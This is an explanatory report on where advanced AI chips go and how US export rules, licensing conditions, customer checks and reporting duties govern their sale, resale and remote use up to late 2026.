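# Where advanced AI chips end up: export, resale and how chip makers account for their hardware

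## Advanced AI chips, how they are sold and why sellers must account for them

Advanced AI chips are processors built to do the huge volume of parallel arithmetic needed to train and run AI systems. Nvidia, based in California, is the largest designer of them. Its chips reach data centres through a long chain of foundries, server makers, distributors, resellers and cloud companies in many countries. Since October 2022, US law has limited where the chips may go and who may have them. Anyone who sells one must therefore account for what it is, who is buying it and where it will end up. This is fairly easy for the first sale and gets much harder after that.

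### What an AI chip is and how to count them

An AI chip, or accelerator, mostly multiplies and adds large grids of numbers, doing thousands of these operations at once, while an ordinary processor works through varied instructions a few at a time. Nvidia's AI chips, such as the H100, H200 and B200, are still called graphics processing units (GPUs) because their design descends from chips that drew images on a screen. Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium do the same job. The research group Epoch AI, in *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), gives the H100's 2022 release price as $34,000 and says one AI chip at full load draws about as much power as a microwave oven.

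One such chip is far too slow to train a leading AI model. A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and training means repeatedly feeding it data, measuring how far its output is from the target and adjusting the weights slightly. Suppose a training run needs 10^26 operations. An H100 can do at most about 2 × 10^15 operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so a single chip would take 5 × 10^10 seconds, or roughly 1,600 years. Twenty thousand of them would take about a month, and in practice longer, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory and from one another.

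Developers have built bigger models largely by buying more hardware. *How AI Chips Are Made*, by Grunewald and Phenicie, cites an estimate that about 40% of the growth in training computation came from using more chips, 33% from longer training and 27% from better chips. Frontier projects now need tens to hundreds of thousands of chips each, according to Epoch AI.

Chips differ so much in power that a count of units can be badly misleading. Analysts usually convert counts to H100-equivalents by multiplying the number of chips by each chip's peak speed and dividing by the peak speed of an H100. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) uses each chip's fastest rating for numbers of eight bits or more. One and a half of Amazon's Trainium2 chips then make one H100-equivalent, so the 1.3 million Trainium2s at two Amazon sites come to a little under 900,000. For Huawei, the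 main Chinese designer, the paper estimates about 200,000 of the older Ascend 910B in 2025, or about 70,000 H100-equivalents, and 600,000 of the newer 910C, or about 460,000. The converted figure can also be higher than the chip count. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that Google shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, or 2 million H100-equivalents.

The unit has an obvious weakness, which is that it rests on one line of a specification sheet. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100 and so counts the same, although it has more and faster memory. Memory and the links between chips matter a great deal for running models, as opposed to training them. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. H100-equivalents are good for adding up stocks of unlike hardware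 and a rough guide at best to what a given cluster can do. (US export rules use a related but different measure, total processing performance or TPP, which multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of its operations.)

According to Epoch AI, the five largest designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by late 2025, with Nvidia accounting for about half of the units and over 66% of the computing capacity. Customs records suggest that 72% of the computing capacity the industry has added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, counting the chips that China makes itself.

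### From designer to data centre

Nvidia designs the B200, but TSMC makes it. TSMC is the Taiwanese foundry that fabricates nearly all leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the high-bandwidth memory that the chip needs and ship it to TSMC, which joins the memory and processor in one package. Few companies are involved up to this point, so a missing chip would concern only Nvidia and a handful of suppliers.

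The finished chip then goes to a server maker such as Supermicro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte or HPE, which builds it into a complete computer. Servers commonly hold eight GPUs, and one of Nvidia's formats puts 72 in a single rack. From this point on, chips change hands as part of a server or rack, so anyone tracking a chip has to track the machine that contains it.

According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), some end customers buy AI chips directly from Nvidia, some buy from a server maker, and some buy through distributors and resellers. There are only a few large distributors, notably TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, and they rarely sell to the end customer. They sell to resellers, which are numerous, often small and scattered around the world. The end customer installs the server in a data centre. This customer may be a company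 that wants the computing power for itself, a cloud company, or a neocloud, which is a firm whose main business is renting out AI computing power. If the computing power is rented out, the tenant uses the chip without ever taking possession of it.

Nvidia deals directly only with its own customers, and on two of the three routes that customer is not the data centre. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, conceded to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that people had smuggled computers with Nvidia chips into China. He said the leak was "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer", as the Associated Press reported in *Jensen Huang concedes that Nvidia chips have been smuggled*. Nvidia requires its direct customers to obey the export rules, but according to Huang in Business Today, it has very little visibility once they resell the systems.

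Huang's description fits the sales channels that Avellar and Grunewald map, although he was under hostile questioning and Nvidia has an interest in describing the chain as too tangled to follow. He probably goes too far in suggesting that a designer learns nothing past the first sale. In August 2025 Nvidia reported $10.1 billion of quarterly revenue from customers that take their invoices in Singapore, and added that the products were "almost always shipped elsewhere", as Fortune (2025) reported. It also stated that 99% of the controlled data centre revenue billed to Singapore came from customers based in the United States. So Nvidia knew where these customers were invoiced and where they were based, and that the products were usually delivered somewhere other than the invoice address. Such figures do not cover what happens after delivery.

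Huang testified that servers often stay in their boxes for weeks or months after delivery before a data centre sets them up. During that time, nobody can confirm their presence by connecting to them, and they are easiest to move.

### The terms of US export law

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, licenses and polices exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. Its rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), continue to apply to a controlled item after it leaves the country. A chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan and a server maker installs in Malaysia can also fall under the EAR, as the "direct product" of US technology or software, even if it never enters the United States. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the rule that began the chip controls, added two direct-product provisions for advanced chips and supercomputers.

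The EAR cover three kinds of movement. Sending a server from the United States to Malaysia is an export. Sending it on from Malaysia to Thailand is a re-export. Handing it from one company to another within Malaysia is an in-country transfer, which can need a licence just as the first shipment did. Diversion means moving a controlled chip to a place, user or use that BIS did not authorise. Smuggling is the most obvious form of diversion, but a chip can also arrive lawfully and later pass to someone who is not allowed to have it.

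Chip export rules often refer to two lists. The Entity List names organisations that may not receive specified US items without a licence. Four of the Chinese entries, for example, date from February 2015 and concern supercomputers that BIS believed were being used for nuclear explosive work. Country Group D:5 lists countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Its membership changes. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) listed 23 members, and National Law Review (2026) counted 22 in November 2026. Macau is not a member, so the chip rules add it by name.

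When a sale needs a licence, the seller applies to BIS, and the outcome depends largely on the policy for that kind of sale. An application will normally fail if the policy is a presumption of denial. If the policy is case-by-case review, BIS and other agencies assess the application on its facts.

Much of a seller's legal exposure under the EAR depends on "knowledge", which doesn't require certainty. A seller has knowledge if it is aware of a high probability that a buyer will pass chips to a forbidden party, and BIS guidance says that a seller may not deliberately stay ignorant. This is the main reason chip sellers have to collect information about their customers, since under a certainty standard their safest policy would be to ask nothing.

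There is also a practical reason, which is that BIS is small compared with the trade it polices. Avellar and Grunewald describe its budget as relatively small and its technology as outdated, and they doubt that even the $450 million the Trump administration has requested for fiscal year 2027 would be enough. They conclude that any workable system of checks will rely on the private companies in the supply chain, which hold most of the records.

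### What the controls are for

The first stated purpose is military. In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, planning and logistics, to run autonomous systems for tasks such as jamming and signals intelligence, and to improve calculations for nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. It also cited mass surveillance as a use. The rule aimed to restrict China's access to the hardware used for these purposes.

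The second purpose is to influence who can build frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time. This purpose was present in 2022 but became prominent in January 2025 with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The Bureau argued that advanced models could help people with little training make chemical or biological weapons, and could support powerful cyberattacks. Training such models takes large clusters of advanced chips. It reasoned that because chips are physical goods that cross borders, a government that controls their export can affect where anyone trains the models.

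The two purposes require different levels of accuracy in chip records. A frontier training cluster has tens of thousands of chips or more, so records of only large movements would largely serve the second aim. The military aim has no such minimum, since some weapons simulation or targeting software could presumably run on far fewer chips. An error of a few hundred chips might be tolerable for the second aim but serious for the military one.

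Huang has long argued that the controls are self-defeating, because they push Chinese buyers towards Chinese chips and shut American companies out of a large market. The government has at times moved towards his position. When BIS loosened the rules for one class of chip in January 2026, it cited the national security benefits of US leadership in AI, although officials had also cited national security when tightening the controls.

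### The sequence of rules

Six steps matter for what follows.

- October 2022: the Bureau of Industry and Security began to require a licence to send specified high-performance chips, and computers containing them, to China or to transfer them within it.
- October 2023: the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) redrew the performance thresholds, added dozens of countries and extended the requirement to buyers anywhere whose own or ultimate parent's headquarters are in Macau or a D:5 country.
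- January 2025: the AI Diffusion Rule set out a licence requirement for advanced chips to every destination in the world, but the government never enforced it.
- April 2025: the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to ship the H20, a chip that the company sold to the Chinese market, and Nvidia (2025) took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and purchase commitments.
- January 2026: the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200 and comparable or weaker chips going from the United States to users in China and Macau, subject to conditions.
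- November 2026: a rule in force since 19 November requires a licence for advanced chips bound for any foreign data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies from Macau or D:5 countries, and for most shipments to five more countries, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the rule and that BIS would not enforce it in the meantime, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* (2025). The text stayed in the regulations until the November 2026 rule formally removed it. For eighteen months the published regulations differed from the enforced ones, and sellers were unsure about older provisions too. On 31 May 2026 BIS had to issue guidance confirming that the 2023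 headquarters test still applied to the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

Accounting for chips requires knowing when each export rule took effect as well as what it restricted. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter that ended on 27 April 2025, before the new licence requirement took effect, and could not ship another $2.5 billion after it. The same chip could be sold lawfully to a customer one week and need a licence the next. An H100-class chip in a Chinese data centre therefore does not prove a violation by itself. Establishing one requires knowing the chip's model, when it arrived and which rule applied.

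### Four questions about one chip

"Tracking" a chip can mean finding out at least four different things: where it is, who holds it, who uses it and for what. Suppose a Singaporean company owns a server in a Malaysian data centre and rents it to a firm whose parent is in Beijing. The firm uses it to recommend products to online shoppers. Any one of these four facts could change while the others stayed the same.

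US rules have gradually come to depend on all four. The 2022 rule was mostly about place, covering chips sent to China or moved within it. Chinese companies could still buy through subsidiaries elsewhere, so the 2023 rule took account of the buyer's headquarters and parent company. Depending on the holder, a shipment elsewhere can even face a stricter test than one to China. Under the January 2026 policy, an application to send H200s to a user inside China gets case-by-case review, while one to send them to a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial.

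The question of who uses a chip is the newest and least settled. It arises from remote access, which WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes as using computing power from chips in another company's data centre, usually by renting it, without receiving the chips. BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside the EAR. The November 2026 rule brings remote access under the EAR once it exceeds 12 million TPP, which National Law Review calculates as 758 H100s. That is a small fraction of a frontier training cluster. The rule also requires the chip seller to obtain information on how the data centre checks its own customers, with whom the seller has no contract. If the data centre refuses, BIS will presume that the seller has knowledge of the forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt first.

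The November rule also depends on what the chips are used for. It exempts commercial recommender systems, the software behind product and video suggestions, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). So the Beijing firm in the example might rent a thousand H100s to recommend products without triggering the new requirement. If it used the same chips to train a general-purpose model, the data centre's operator would need a licence, even though the chips' location, owner and tenant had not changed.

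Avellar and Grunewald similarly sort the available checks into location, end user and end use, but their second group includes both those who acquire chips and those who only access them. These two are worth separating because identifying them takes different evidence. A visit to the Malaysian site could confirm that the server is there, and company records could confirm that the Singaporean firm owns it. Neither would reveal the tenant from Beijing, whose name appears only in the cloud operator's customer files.

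## Deciding whether a sale needs a licence

A seller first works out whether the chip is powerful enough to fall under the AI chip rules. If it is, the seller checks the destination country, and then where the buyer and its ultimate parent company are headquartered. Either the destination or a headquarters location can trigger a licence requirement on its own. If a licence is required, the seller checks for an exception, and applies to BIS for a licence if there is none.

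### How powerful the chip is

The rules measure a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP. The definition, which National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives in words, comes to this:

TPP = 2 × peak multiply-accumulate steps per second (in trillions) × bit length of the operation

A multiply-accumulate step is one multiplication followed by one addition. Chip makers already count it as two operations, so a seller can skip the doubling and multiply the advertised speed by the bit length. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. It is half as fast on 16-bit numbers, but the bit length doubles, so the result is the same. The H200 also comes to 15,832, and the newer B200 comes to 4,500 × 8 = 36,000.

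If different number formats give different results, a chip's TPP is the highest one. National Law Review puts the B300's TPP at 54,000, 50% higher than the B200's, because the B300 is faster at 4-bit arithmetic (13,500 × 4 = 54,000). The two chips are about equally fast on 8-bit numbers, so an analyst who converts chips to H100-equivalents by 8-bit speed would treat them alike, even though their TPPs differ under the export rules. Data sheets can also be misleading when they list speeds "with sparsity", which assume that the chip can skip half of the numbers because they are zeros. TPP uses the lower, dense figure.

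If the rules used TPP alone, a buyer could get the same computing power from a larger number of small chips. In October 2023 BIS added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Mondaq explained at the time that the aim was to prevent this workaround. An H100 measures about 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is about 19.

A chip falls into the stricter control class, 3A090.a, if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. If a designer cut an H100 into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 3,958, under 4,800, but all four would remain in the class because their density would still be 19. A second class, 3A090.b, covers somewhat weaker chips. The November 2026 rule changed none of these thresholds, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced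 Semiconductors* (2026).

3A090 is an export control classification number, the code that a seller puts on its paperwork. Holland & Knight's *Commerce Department Rolls Out Measures To Strengthen Export Controls On China* (2022) explains that computers, circuit boards and components containing 3A090.a chips have their own number, 4A090. Some servers are classified under another number because of a different feature, such as encryption, but a ".z" at the end of that number means the AI chip controls still apply. A chip also remains subject to the rules when it is built into a foreign-made server.

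A chip can fall below the performance thresholds and still need a licence. Nvidia's H20 has a TPP of about 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, just under the thresholds for 3A090.b, and Nvidia presumably designed it that way. Those figures did not trigger a licence requirement, but in April 2025 the government imposed one by letter on the H20 and other chips that match its memory or interconnect bandwidth, neither of which is used to calculate TPP.

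A foundry or packaging company that makes an advanced logic chip must presume that the chip belongs in 3A090.a unless the designer is approved or authorised or the manufacturer can show otherwise. The November rule removed some of the ways to rebut this presumption for designers in China and many other countries. Holland & Knight point out that Israeli designers cannot qualify as "authorised", so those that BIS has not already approved face immediate disruption.

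### Where it is going and who is buying

The November 2026 rule replaced the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement with a list of destinations and kept the 2023 headquarters test. In early December 2026, the licensing rules for a 3A090.a chip, or a server containing one, were roughly as follows.

| Destination or buyer | Licence needed? | How BIS reviews an application |
|---|---|---|
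| User in China or Macau, H200-class chip or weaker, shipped from the United States | Yes | Case by case, if the seller meets the conditions |
| Any other shipment to Macau or a D:5 country | Yes | Presumption of denial |
| Buyer elsewhere with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country | Yes | Presumption of denial |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Yes, unless the recipient is a US company and the seller reports monthly | Case by case |
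| Countries in groups D:1 and D:4 | Yes, with exemptions for some friendly countries | Presumption of approval |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes, except for the government and pre-approved companies | Presumption of approval |
| Most other countries | Not on account of the destination | – |

Groups D:1 and D:4 contain countries that raise concerns about national security and missile technology. According to Mondaq's list, they included Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Kazakhstan and Vietnam in 2023. The November rule separately controls computing power rented to Chinese companies, and this control applies to data centres in every foreign country, so the last row is less permissive than it looks.

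The table follows the text of the January 2026 rule where summaries differ. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes case-by-case review as open to some companies headquartered in China as well as to shipments there, but the rule limits it to users located in China or Macau.

A seller applying the headquarters test can learn very little from a delivery address, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* noted after the May 2026 guidance. BIS has since gone further, maintaining that the test has always covered sales in which a Chinese company is the real purchaser, even indirectly, and another firm takes delivery. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past deployments "significant but contestable", but a cautious seller will still ask who is paying.

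Few exceptions to the licence requirement remain. The November rule abolished two from the AI Diffusion Rule, one for trusted countries and one for small orders, and kept one for companies that handle the chips in manufacturing. BIS has also had lighter procedures for chips not meant for data centres. Mondaq's *China Semiconductor Export Regulations, Episode V* (2024) describes how a seller could notify BIS of such a shipment to China, wait 25 days and go ahead if BIS agreed.

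### The five-country requirement

Until November 2026, a seller could ship B200s to a Malaysian company without a licence if the company had no Chinese parent and the seller did not know of a forbidden use. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) ended such licence-free sales to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries, and the Bureau threatened import restrictions and other penalties against governments that tolerate evasion.

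National Law Review reports that as controls on China tightened, the four Southeast Asian countries rose into the top ten importers of advanced US chips, well above what the size of their economies would suggest. Chinese customers probably rented much of that hardware, apparently lawfully, and import figures cannot distinguish rental from smuggling. The figures are a reason to look harder at a region, but they are weak evidence about any one shipment, and they do not explain Brazil.

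WilmerHale stresses that the licence requirement depends on the destination and applies regardless of use. It also covers transfers within each country. A Singaporean distributor that sells a server to a Singaporean reseller may need a licence for the sale, and the reseller may need another to pass the server on. When BIS reviews an application, it considers how effective the country's own export controls are and how well its government cooperates on enforcement, so weaknesses in either can count against even a careful buyer.

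A seller can ship without a licence if the final recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, but the seller must report to BIS every month. The report is due on the first business day of the following month, according to National Law Review (2026). It lists the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any further end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date.

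BIS has lacked a running count of the chips that US companies receive in the five countries, and these reports should provide one. But the required contents, as Greenberg Traurig list them, do not include serial numbers. BIS could learn that 2,000 B200s went to a site near Kuala Lumpur in December, but could not tell from the report whether a particular B200 found elsewhere was one of them. The reporting duty also covers only shipments and transfers, so a server that stays in place generates no further reports, and neither does one that somebody moves secretly.

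The rule gave qualifying shipments already in transit when it took effect 30 days' grace. Early reports from Singapore describe shipments stalling while companies work out what they must provide. According to The Business Times' *The opportunity for Singapore in tighter export controls*, buyers there must now tell suppliers what will happen to the products downstream, information the buyers may not easily have. Nvidia and other suppliers have reportedly paused or reduced deliveries, although Singapore's government said these reports were unconfirmed. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the rule's terms.

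### H200s for China

The January 2026 policy allowed case-by-case review for a limited range of chip sales to China itself. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is well below both limits. AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of 20,919, is below the TPP limit by less than half a per cent, and BIS probably set that limit with the chip in mind. The B200 is far above it. Mathur (2026) reported in *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* that Nvidia also asked for permission to sell Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, to China, but that the administration did not approve the request.

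Among other things, the seller must certify to the Bureau of Industry and Security that the exports will not delay any order from a US customer or divert foundry capacity from chips for US users. The total TPP of a given chip sent to China and Macau also may not exceed half the TPP of the same chip shipped to US customers since its launch. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to US customers, it could send up to 500,000 to China and Macau.

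The seller must also describe the buyer's customer checks and physical security, and confirm that no military or weapons user will have the chips or remote access to them. If the buyer rents out computing power, the application must list any intended remote users whose location, headquarters or ultimate parent is in any of eight places, including China and Russia. Such a buyer must not give the weights of models trained on the chips to anyone not disclosed in the application, unless BIS agrees.

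Finally, an independent laboratory in the United States must test every shipment before export. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the US and no stake in the sale. It checks that the chips are no more powerful than the application states, and may do this by testing a sample it picks from each batch. The test guards against someone shipping a stronger chip under the H200's name, but does not affect where the chips go afterwards.

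The government also uses the testing condition to collect its 25% charge. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips must enter the United States to reach the laboratory, and they would presumably incur a 25% import tariff on arrival, as *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) explains. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why the government charges for the chips when they enter the country. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* instead gives the government's share as 15% of revenue, which was the figure in an August 2025 arrangement for the H20.

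Licensed sales to China started slowly and soon stopped. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to Reuters reporting carried in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Stan's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (2026) reports that the first H200s had shipped by late August 2026, when Nvidia still forecast no data-centre revenue from China. In the quarter that ended on 25 October, the company sold $2.4 billion of licensed products to China, about 2% of its revenue. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) cautions that this figure covers the whole Hopper generation, not just the H200. On 17 November, interim chief executive Colette Kress announced that the licensed shipments had ended and gave no reason.

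Beijing, which wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, also withheld approval for large-scale imports. Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in November, pending entry to the mainland, and that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000.

These figures are hard to reconcile. At the H100's release price of $34,000, $2.4 billion would buy about 70,000 chips, which is consistent with several companies receiving 10,000 each. The 600,000 in Hong Kong would be worth about $20 billion at that price, and Nvidia has reported nothing close to that in licensed sales. The company may not yet have booked most of them as sold, or the Reuters figure may be too high. If all 600,000 were exported under the January policy, its cap means Nvidia must have shipped at least 1.2 million H200s to US customers. Sellers must give BIS the figures that would settle this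 when they apply for a licence, but outsiders do not have them.

US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so the US counts the chips stocked in Hong Kong as having already reached China, while Beijing counts them as not yet imported.

### Access in exchange for reporting

Licensing one sale at a time is slow for a company that builds data centres continuously. BIS has therefore tried approving the buyer in advance and asking for regular reports in return.

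The Data Center Validated End User programme, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created in 2024, was the most developed version. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* describes it as a way to send chips and other necessary equipment to "trusted end users that meet certain prerequisites". An approved data centre could receive controlled chips without a separate licence for each shipment, but had to keep inventory logs and report to BIS every six months. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 split the programme in two. According to JD Supra, a universal authorisation let companies from the United States and close allies build in most of the world, and a national one served companies from most other countries.

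This was a good design for keeping track of chips. An ordinary licence produces most of its information before the sale, whereas a half-yearly inventory would show a discrepancy within months if the operator reported honestly. *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also describes the programme as a source of visibility for the US government. The November 2026 rule nevertheless abolished it along with the rest of the AI Diffusion Rule. A general Validated End User programme survives, but BIS can withdraw the status quickly. In August 2025 it did so for foreign-owned chip factories in China, which then had 120 days to obtain licences.

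The Trump administration has preferred to approve named companies. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised two AI companies, G42 in Abu Dhabi and the state-backed Humain in Saudi Arabia, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each, subject to security and reporting requirements. If the chips are B300s, each allocation comes to 1.89 billion TPP, the same as about 119,000 H100s. That is enough for a frontier training cluster, so the value of the approvals to the United States depends heavily on how good the reporting is, and the government has published little about the reporting.

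In July 2026 BIS eased the terms for the UAE, moving it into a group of favoured countries and approving its government and certain companies to receive AI chips there without a licence, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026). BIS did not name the companies in the announcement. It cited the UAE's commitment to preventing diversion, its military partnership with the United States and its promise to invest in American data centres. Saudi buyers have no such exemption, though their applications should benefit from a presumption of approval.

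### What a licence can make a buyer disclose

The seller usually applies for the licence, but the buyer holds much of the information BIS wants. BIS can get it through a licence condition, which makes the sale depend on the buyer providing it. A Chinese cloud company has no general duty to tell the US government who its customers are, but if it wants H200s it must give the seller a list of intended remote users, which the seller must pass on to BIS. BIS can also require the buyer to describe its security and how it checks its customers, and can refuse the application if the answers are poor.

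A condition works less well when it depends on facts the buyer does not have. A reseller may not know its customer's plans, and a data centre may not know that its tenant is working for somebody else. The H200 list also covers only users from eight places, so a buyer who took a shell company's papers at face value would leave it off the list if a Chinese firm controlled it through an undisclosed owner in, say, Cyprus. And the list covers "intended" users at the time of application, but a data centre's customers can change every month.

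The Bureau reserves the right to check the certifications by any method it thinks appropriate. In its paperwork estimate, it expected about 100 more applications a year and 28.3 more hours of work for applicants in total, or about 17 minutes per application. That may be enough time to fill in a form but is hardly enough to investigate a cloud company's tenants, so the estimate doesn't suggest a thorough process.

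Penalties make lying or carelessness expensive, mainly for sellers. In February 2026 Applied Materials, a US maker of chip-making equipment, agreed to pay about $252 million for sending machines to a listed Chinese company through South Korea without a licence. This was twice the value of the goods and the most the law allows. Foreign firms can be penalised too. Bosch, the German engineering group, agreed in June to pay $36 million over shipments to Huawei. Both companies had ongoing business to protect. A buyer that exists only to obtain one consignment has much less to lose, and refusing it a second licence does not recover the first shipment.

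## Checking who the buyer is and what the chips are for

Whether a sale needs a licence depends largely on facts about the buyer, most of which the buyer supplies. Sellers collect and test these facts through know-your-customer (KYC) checks. BIS can send an officer to visit the buyer before deciding on a licence application, as Diaz Trade Law's *BIS End-Use Checks* explains. If the sale needs no licence, the seller may be the only one who examines the buyer before the chips leave.

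### What the seller asks for

BIS sets out the basic procedure in guidance attached to the EAR, *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*. If nothing about an order looks suspicious, the seller can generally rely on what the customer says about who it is and how it will use the goods. If there is a suspicious circumstance, or "red flag", the seller must investigate. If it ships without a satisfactory explanation, it risks being found to have had "knowledge" of a violation.

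BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) advises sellers of AI chips to start by collecting each customer's name, address, website and line of business, plus a copy of the business licence if the customer is new. The customer should state whether it will use the chips, keep them in stock, resell them or rent out their computing power, and where it will install them. It should also name the end user, if that is someone else, and say where both companies, or their ultimate parents, are headquartered. It should then sign a certification that it will obey the EAR and pass the same obligation on to later buyers.

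Avellar and Grunewald report that exporters currently mostly just collect documents of this kind, though some also compare them with local business registries. For high-risk sales they propose "enhanced" KYC, which adds the names of directors and significant shareholders, exact shareholdings and a systematic search for links to restricted organisations.

The KYC guidance does not change the law, and BIS presents much of the May 2025 list as good practice. The November 2026 rule is stricter and requires sellers to ask how a data centre checks its own customers. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a seller that ships without a licence must also warn the recipient in writing that a later change in who uses the computing power may need BIS's approval.

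### Finding the owner

A beneficial owner is the person or company that ultimately owns a business, often through several other companies. A German firm's registered shareholder might be a Dutch holding company whose parent is in Shenzhen, so a seller applying the headquarters test has to trace ownership all the way to the ultimate owner.

BIS adopted another ownership test, the Affiliates Rule, in September 2025 and suspended it in November as part of a trade truce with China. The suspension now runs to 10 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule*. The rule extends Entity List restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties own at least half. Listed parties' stakes are added together, so two shareholders with 30% and 20% are enough. The rule also covers indirect ownership. If a listed company owns half of company A, and A owns half of company B, the rule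 covers B even though the listed company's indirect share of B is only a quarter. But the test is based on ownership, not control, so a listed company could hold 49% and appoint the whole board without triggering the rule.

While the rule is suspended, a legally separate subsidiary of a listed company is not covered by its parent's listing. This matters less for AI chips than for most goods, because the headquarters test already covers Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. The gap probably matters most inside China. The H200 policy in the Federal Register (2026) excludes transactions that involve Entity List parties, but it would exclude an unlisted subsidiary of a listed group only if the subsidiary failed some other condition, such as the exclusion of military users.

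### Screening names

The seller then compares the names of the buyer, its owners and everyone else in the deal with official lists. The US government's Consolidated Screening List combines the main ones, including the Entity List and the Treasury's sanctions list. Companies can use software for this, but Avellar and Grunewald warn that software with incomplete or outdated corporate data may miss a buyer behind a complex corporate structure. BIS also suggests comparing addresses, because a new firm at or near a listed company's address deserves a closer look.

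A sale may still need a licence even if screening the buyer finds no match. Container Manufacturing, an Ohio company that makes machinery for making drinks cans, periodically screened its Russian customer and apparently found no match, but the parts it sold needed a licence for Russia whoever the buyer was. In December 2024 the company's bank refused to process payments connected with the customer. The company consulted outside lawyers but carried on, and asked whether one of the customer's partners could re-issue the orders in its own name. It settled with BIS in August 2026 for $1 million, nearly four times the value of the parts, according to Mondaq's *BIS Settlement Highlights Russia Export Control Risks For EAR99 Items*. BIS considered the bank's refusal a red flag that the company should have resolved before it shipped anything more.

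### Red flags and self-blinding

Many red flags are mismatches between the order and the customer. BIS's example is a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers. Its additional flags for AI chips include a large order from a residential address, a supposed end user whose address is a law office, and a data centre that cannot confirm it has enough power, cooling or space. Another flag is a cloud company that cannot confirm that its users are all headquartered outside China.

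The flags vary a lot in how strongly they suggest diversion. One flag is a customer that received no advanced AI chips before October 2022, which describes every neocloud that started after that date. A seller that rejected all such buyers would lose much of its legitimate business, so this flag is better treated as a reason to ask more questions than as evidence of diversion.

When a flag appears, the seller should ask about it, obtain evidence and reassess the whole order. If the evidence resolves the concern, the sale can go ahead. If doubts remain, the seller should either drop the sale or submit the facts to BIS, usually in a licence application, and wait. The guidance does not require a seller that drops a sale to tell BIS why, so a rejected buyer can approach another seller who may not know about the refusal.

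BIS calls deliberate ignorance "self-blinding". A company may not, for instance, have its sales staff tell customers not to mention where the goods are going. Such a policy doesn't protect it from liability, and BIS would usually treat the policy as an aggravating factor in a penalty case. BIS can also attribute an employee's knowledge to the company. If a salesperson hears that the servers are going on to Shenzhen and tells nobody, the company may still be liable, and BIS may also regard the lack of a procedure for reporting such concerns as self-blinding.

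The ban on self-blinding covers information that would reach the company "in the normal course of business". A chip designer that sells through distributors normally hears much less about end users than one that sells directly, and choosing to sell this way for ordinary commercial reasons probably would not count as self-blinding.

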